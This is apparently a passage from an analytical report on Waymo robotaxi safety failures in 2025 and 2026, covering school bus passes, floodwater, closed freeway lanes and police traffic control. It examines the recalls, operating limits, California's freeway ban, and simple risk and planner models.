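Waymo has released one rough figure for how often its cars encounter school buses. In January 2026, Peña said that they "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A system could do that and still fail quite often. Koopman puts the Austin fleet at 200 cars, or about 7% of the vehicles in the recall. If the whole fleet had between 2,000 and 9,000 encounters a week and Austin had 7% of them, Austin's 1.5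 recorded passes a week in the autumn of 2025 would mean roughly one failure per 90 to 400 encounters. The real figure could lie outside that range, since Austin's cars may meet more or fewer buses than average and Waymo hasn't defined an encounter.

The count of passes is also incomplete. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district searched its footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta video appeared. Its bus drivers had reported no passes. Education Week (2026) found that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, although Waymo has a large fleet there. The cars may have behaved better in Los Angeles, but a district without a similar camera system would probably have missed most passes.

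Waymo said in response to the recall query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that account is complete, it is meaningful evidence of progress. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the earlier pace of 0.4 to 0.5 passes a week, Austin alone would have recorded eight to ten in that time, and recording none would be very unlikely by chance.

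The improvement would not all be due to the November hotfix, because Austin was still recording passes four months after it. Waymo may have changed the model, the instructions to remote assistants or the routes its cars take at school hours. Changing the routes would reduce citations without making a car more likely to stop for a bus. Some passes may also have gone uncited, as happened with the event of September 22, 2025, which Waymo found itself.

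The NTSB's investigation may establish more about the causes. The agency opened it in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions and safety recommendations will probably come in early 2027.

### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo has repeatedly compared its cars with human drivers. Peña told CBS News that he was confident their performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Austin's cameras provide some basis for comparison because they also record human drivers, and the district issued more than 7,000 violations in the first half of the school year. But Waymo has not published a failure rate per encounter for its cars or for human drivers.

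Koopman tried to compare violations per vehicle. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars. The rate for residents' cars was roughly one per 100, based on about 700,000 residents in the area and perhaps two cars per household. By this measure, Waymo's rate was about 12 times as high.

However, robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week for an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out at about 1,000 miles a week per vehicle. If that is about four times as far as a private car goes, the gap shrinks to a factor of three. Most of the passes in Koopman's total also happened before the hotfix was complete. At the later rate of about 0.4 passes a week, the same calculation puts Waymo roughly level with human drivers. These estimates assume that robotaxis and private cars meet school buses equally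 often per mile, which may be badly wrong, but they don't support the December 2025 claim that the hotfix had made Waymo clearly better than human drivers.

Waymo also cites its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, which it puts at a twelfth of the human rate. But that figure doesn't measure how often its cars pass stopped school buses, because none of the known passes led to a collision. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small. Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's rate was higher.

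An Austin police official pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first half of the school year did not receive a second one, while Waymo received 24. Taken literally, the comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its violations were spread over about 200 cars. But those cars run the same software, and a correction reaches all of them within days. Waymo should therefore be able to learn from one violation faster than a city of separate drivers can, provided its engineers have found the right cause.

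The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, and said that Waymo refused. Koopman recommended the same suspension until Waymo could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem. This would have protected children even if no one knew the cause. Meanwhile, Waymo could have tested new software with safety drivers on board and used those drives to measure how often its cars failed to stop.

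## Waymo, floodwater and freeway work zones

In Austin, Waymo refused to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. But after its cars drove into floodwater and freeway work zones in 2026, the company kept them away from places where that might happen again. It could impose these limits within hours, before engineers changed how the cars drive. Waymo also released a software fix for the work zones in June, but by October its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again.

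### Floodwater and operating limits

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

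The car detected the water but responded wrongly. Slowing down and driving on is right for most water on a road, because most of it is shallow and a car that stops in a 40 mph lane may get hit from behind. The software probably needed a better estimate of depth, or a lower threshold for stopping when the depth was unclear. More recordings of people slowing for puddles and driving on would not provide either of these.

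On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 recalled vehicles had these limits by the end of the day, whereas the school bus hotfix had taken weeks. But Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and on May 11 NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

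In the risk sum given earlier, an operating limit lowers $f(s)$, the number of times the car meets a situation, and leaves $p(s)$, its chance of failing there, as it was. If the limit prevents a share $c$ of the encounters, the expected number of failures falls from $fp$ to

$$(1-c)\,f\,p.$$

The following figures are invented.

| Hypothetical year | Encounters with impassable water | Chance of driving in | Expected failures |
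|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Operating limit that prevents 90% of encounters | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Software fix without a limit | 50 | 2% | 1 |

Both fixes reduce the failures from ten to one, so incident reports alone would not be enough to distinguish them. But in a storm that nobody forecast, a car protected only by the limit still has a one in five chance of driving into the water, while a car with the software fix has a one in fifty chance.

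Waymo's limits did not prevent every encounter with floodwater. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A June TechCrunch report, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall*, adds that Waymo had periodically paused service in severe weather that could bring flooding. These pauses apply the same limit more widely, so they prevent more encounters, but only if somebody expects the flood. Passengers also lose service on streets that stay dry.

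Whether the May entries count as a recurrence again depends on how the failure is defined. The recall covers higher-speed roads, and some of the streets in Georgia and Texas may have been slower. If the failure is driving into impassable water on any road, it did recur, which is unsurprising because the interim remedy didn't change what the car does when it meets water. The May entries are therefore evidence about how well Waymo predicted floods, but hardly any about whether retraining works.

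A limit can also slow the permanent fix. Cars that avoid floods record fewer of them, so engineers have less data for training and testing unless they generate flood scenes or send out cars with safety drivers.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes all six to the cars not recognising the signs.

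Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including what it called "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". It gave no further details. Since the Phoenix closures were planned, one likely measure was to get the road authority's schedule and route cars around the work. That would also be an operating limit, and it would cover only closures that were on the schedule and at the listed location.

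On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction. They drove between the cones that marked off the closed lane next to them. The next day, Waymo took its cars off all freeways until it could find and address the causes.

A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one of the May incidents. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when the lanes began to merge, with construction signs, lights and police ahead, and the car sped up. The Western Journal's *Thousands of Self-Driving Cars Recalled After Vehicles Drove Through Construction Zones* places the incident on Highway 101 and quotes Slade as saying that the car went through the cones before it accelerated. A highway patrol officer chased the car.

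The 13 cars provide less evidence than 13 independent failures would. They ran similar software, and several probably reached the same closure within hours of one another, so if one drove in, the next was likely to do the same. The number of different closures the cars entered, which could be as low as three, is more useful for judging a fix than the number of cars.

### The stated causes and the June remedy

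Waymo said the May entries happened because the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, had not recognised the zone, or both.

A simplified planner shows how the two causes interact. Suppose it compares two paths. Staying in the open lane brings the car close to a merging truck, which carries a penalty $H$. Moving between the cones avoids the truck, but entering a closed lane carries a penalty $C$, which the planner multiplies by $q$, its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. The car drives between the cones whenever

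$$qC < H.$$

If $H = 5$ and $C = 4$, the car enters the closed lane even when $q = 1$, because the priorities are wrong. If engineers raise $C$ to 20, the car stays out when $q = 0.9$. But if it hardly recognises the closure and $q = 0.2$, the expected penalty for entering is only 4, which is less than $H$, so the car still drives in. Correcting the priorities doesn't help much until recognition is also good enough.

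Raising $C$ to 30 would keep the car out even then. But the car would also not swerve into an open lane to avoid a real danger if a stray cone there made $q$ 0.2, which would be displacement. Nothing in the public record indicates that Waymo's remedy had this effect. Still, priorities of this kind are likely to cause displacement, as with the older feature that made cars pull away from school buses to get out of the way.

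On June 8, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. All had the fifth-generation driving system, because only those vehicles could use freeways without a driver. In its first report to NHTSA, dated June 17, Waymo wrote that corrected cars "operate using the latest scope of operation", the phrase it had used for the floodwater limits. By July 2, when it amended the report to say that they "receive the latest software release", Waymo had replaced a limit with a change to how the cars drive.

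The amended report lists several parts, which act on different terms of the risk sum:

- Better recognition of construction zones and a higher priority for avoiding them should lower $p$, the chance that a car which meets a closure drives into it.
- Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them lower $f$, as in April.
- Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone, better responses to emergency vehicles there, and more ways for remote assistants to help should all lower $h$, the harm once a car has got in.

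The last group would not reduce how often cars enter closed lanes, though it might protect road workers. Even a remedy that worked as intended could therefore leave some cars entering those lanes, but more slowly than before.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had the software in every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says only that freeway service resumed in the summer, which fits a gradual return starting on June 25.

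### Closed lanes again in October and November

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. By October 1, every car covered by the June recall had been running the remedy for three months. These incidents are therefore much better evidence of recurrence than Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, because NHTSA did not know which Teslas had the update.

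Between the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents, 13 cars entered construction zones in 38 days. The 11 later incidents occurred over 40 days. The remedy may still have helped despite the similar pace, because Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September and had more cars, so its cars probably passed more closures. The spring figure also includes a period when Waymo had restricted freeway driving.

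There are no known incidents from the 14 weeks between June 25 and October 1, but Waymo may have started its count in October. If there were none, the remedy could have worked until something changed, such as a later software release, unfamiliar roads in Austin, or the arrival on freeways of cars with the sixth-generation system, which the new recall also covers. If a later release undid the improvement, the autumn incidents would be a regression, and retraining on more closures might be the wrong response.

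The sources are unclear about the dates in early November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US-101 near Burlingame on November 5, according to Associated Press (2026). Engadget describes three separate occasions, but Associated Press and CBS News both treat it as one incident. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall filing, which gives November 9 as the date three cars entered lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction."

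These could be two events, with the cars of November 5 among the first eight incidents, or one event that one of the accounts misdates. The order matters because on November 6 Waymo made a change, which Wilkins calls a software update, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Only entries after that date, such as those reported on November 9, can count against the change. The word "exposure" suggests that it worked at least partly by keeping cars away from closures. If so, the November 9 entries would again show a gap in a limit on where the cars drive, rather than the failure of a new driving behaviour.

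### Whether it was the same failure

The three groups of incidents differ in how the road crews had marked the closure and how the cars got in.

| Incidents | Cars | What marked the closure | How the cars entered | Cause given by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | 6 | Ramp closure signs | Past the signs | Did not recognise the signs |
| Bay Area, May 18 | 7 | Cones beside the open lane | Between the cones | Wrong priority, zone not recognised, or both |
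| US-101 near Burlingame, November 5 | 3 | Not described | Not described | Closed lanes not properly recognised or avoided |
| November 9 | 3 | Cones | Not described | The same |

The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents look like two variants of one failure mode. In both, cars entered a closed part of the freeway, but avoiding it required reading a sign before a ramp in Phoenix and interpreting a line of cones in the Bay Area. A fix based on ramp signs or a schedule of closures could therefore have worked in Phoenix without helping in the Bay Area on May 18. By the broad definition, the failure had already recurred once before the June recall.

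The November incidents are closer to those of May. Cones marked the closure on November 9, as they had on May 18, and Slade's ride was on US-101, the same highway as the Burlingame closure. US-101 passes Burlingame on the way from San Mateo to San Francisco, so the two sites may have been only a few miles apart. The failure probably recurred in conditions much like those that prompted the fix, and there is little sign that it had moved to a rarer kind of closure. This is a worse result for the June remedy than a failure in an unusual layout would have been.

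The comparison can't go further without details such as cone spacing, lighting and the traffic alongside. Small differences may matter a lot, as missing signs and cones did in the Fail2Drive tests. If a car identifies closures by their cones, a gap between two cones that is a metre wider than those in the training data might have a similar effect.

Waymo also described the cause differently in its November filing, as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Public accounts of the filing don't repeat the point about other freeway hazards. The June software may have corrected the priorities while recognition remained too weak, as in the planner with $C = 20$ and $q = 0.2$. But "failing to avoid" could also describe a wrong priority. As with the school buses, engineers may have removed one cause and left another that leads to the same result.

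None of this isolates the effect of retraining. Waymo presumably used new training data to improve recognition of work zones, but it could have changed the priorities in either the trained model or the separate layer that checks each path.

### Police on the freeway and at an intersection

On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to slow or hold the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's DMV cited this incident and the Burlingame closure in explaining its decision to act.

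The traffic break is better treated as a separate failure mode, because the lanes ahead were not closed for construction and the car had to recognise what moving police vehicles were doing rather than a fixed row of cones. Waymo's count of eight incidents runs to the same day and might include this one, since the new recall concerns closed lanes in general. Even so, better cone recognition would not have prevented it.

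The June remedy had also changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The change therefore didn't apply to a traffic break on an open freeway. If engineers had defined the problem in May as a failure to respond to police on freeways, they might have tested for traffic breaks too.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes (26E086) and one for what it calls manual traffic control (26E087). The second recall stems from a crash on May 8 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

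The car had interpreted the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. No later failure of this kind is publicly known, but a few weeks is a short time to look for one. Nothing public links this failure to the traffic break, although both involve police and were in the news the same month.

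### California's freeway ban

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Until then, it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

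The pause is also the interim remedy for the new closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. It had taken its cars off freeways twice in six months for the same problem, and had issued a software remedy between the two pauses.

The freeway pause is a more reliable operating limit than the one for floods. Freeway locations are fixed and mapped, so Waymo can prevent almost every encounter with a closed freeway lane, and $c$ is close to 1. But passengers still want to make the same journeys, so trips that used a freeway now take surface streets, which have more intersections, pedestrians and cyclists. The pause therefore lowers $f$ for closed freeway lanes but raises it for many other situations, and total risk could rise or fall.

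The DMV will review the ban once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can gather that evidence in its freeway tests, which are continuing with specialists behind the wheel. A clean record during the pause can't provide it, because the cars covered by the pause don't encounter the closures.

The amount of testing needed depends on the failure rate the DMV will accept. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of the closures it encounters, Waymo would need about 300 closures without an entry. These would have to be at different sites and include ramp signs as well as cones, and the engineers should not have trained the software on them. Driving past one site in Burlingame 300 times would show little, because cars with the same software tend to all pass or all fail there.
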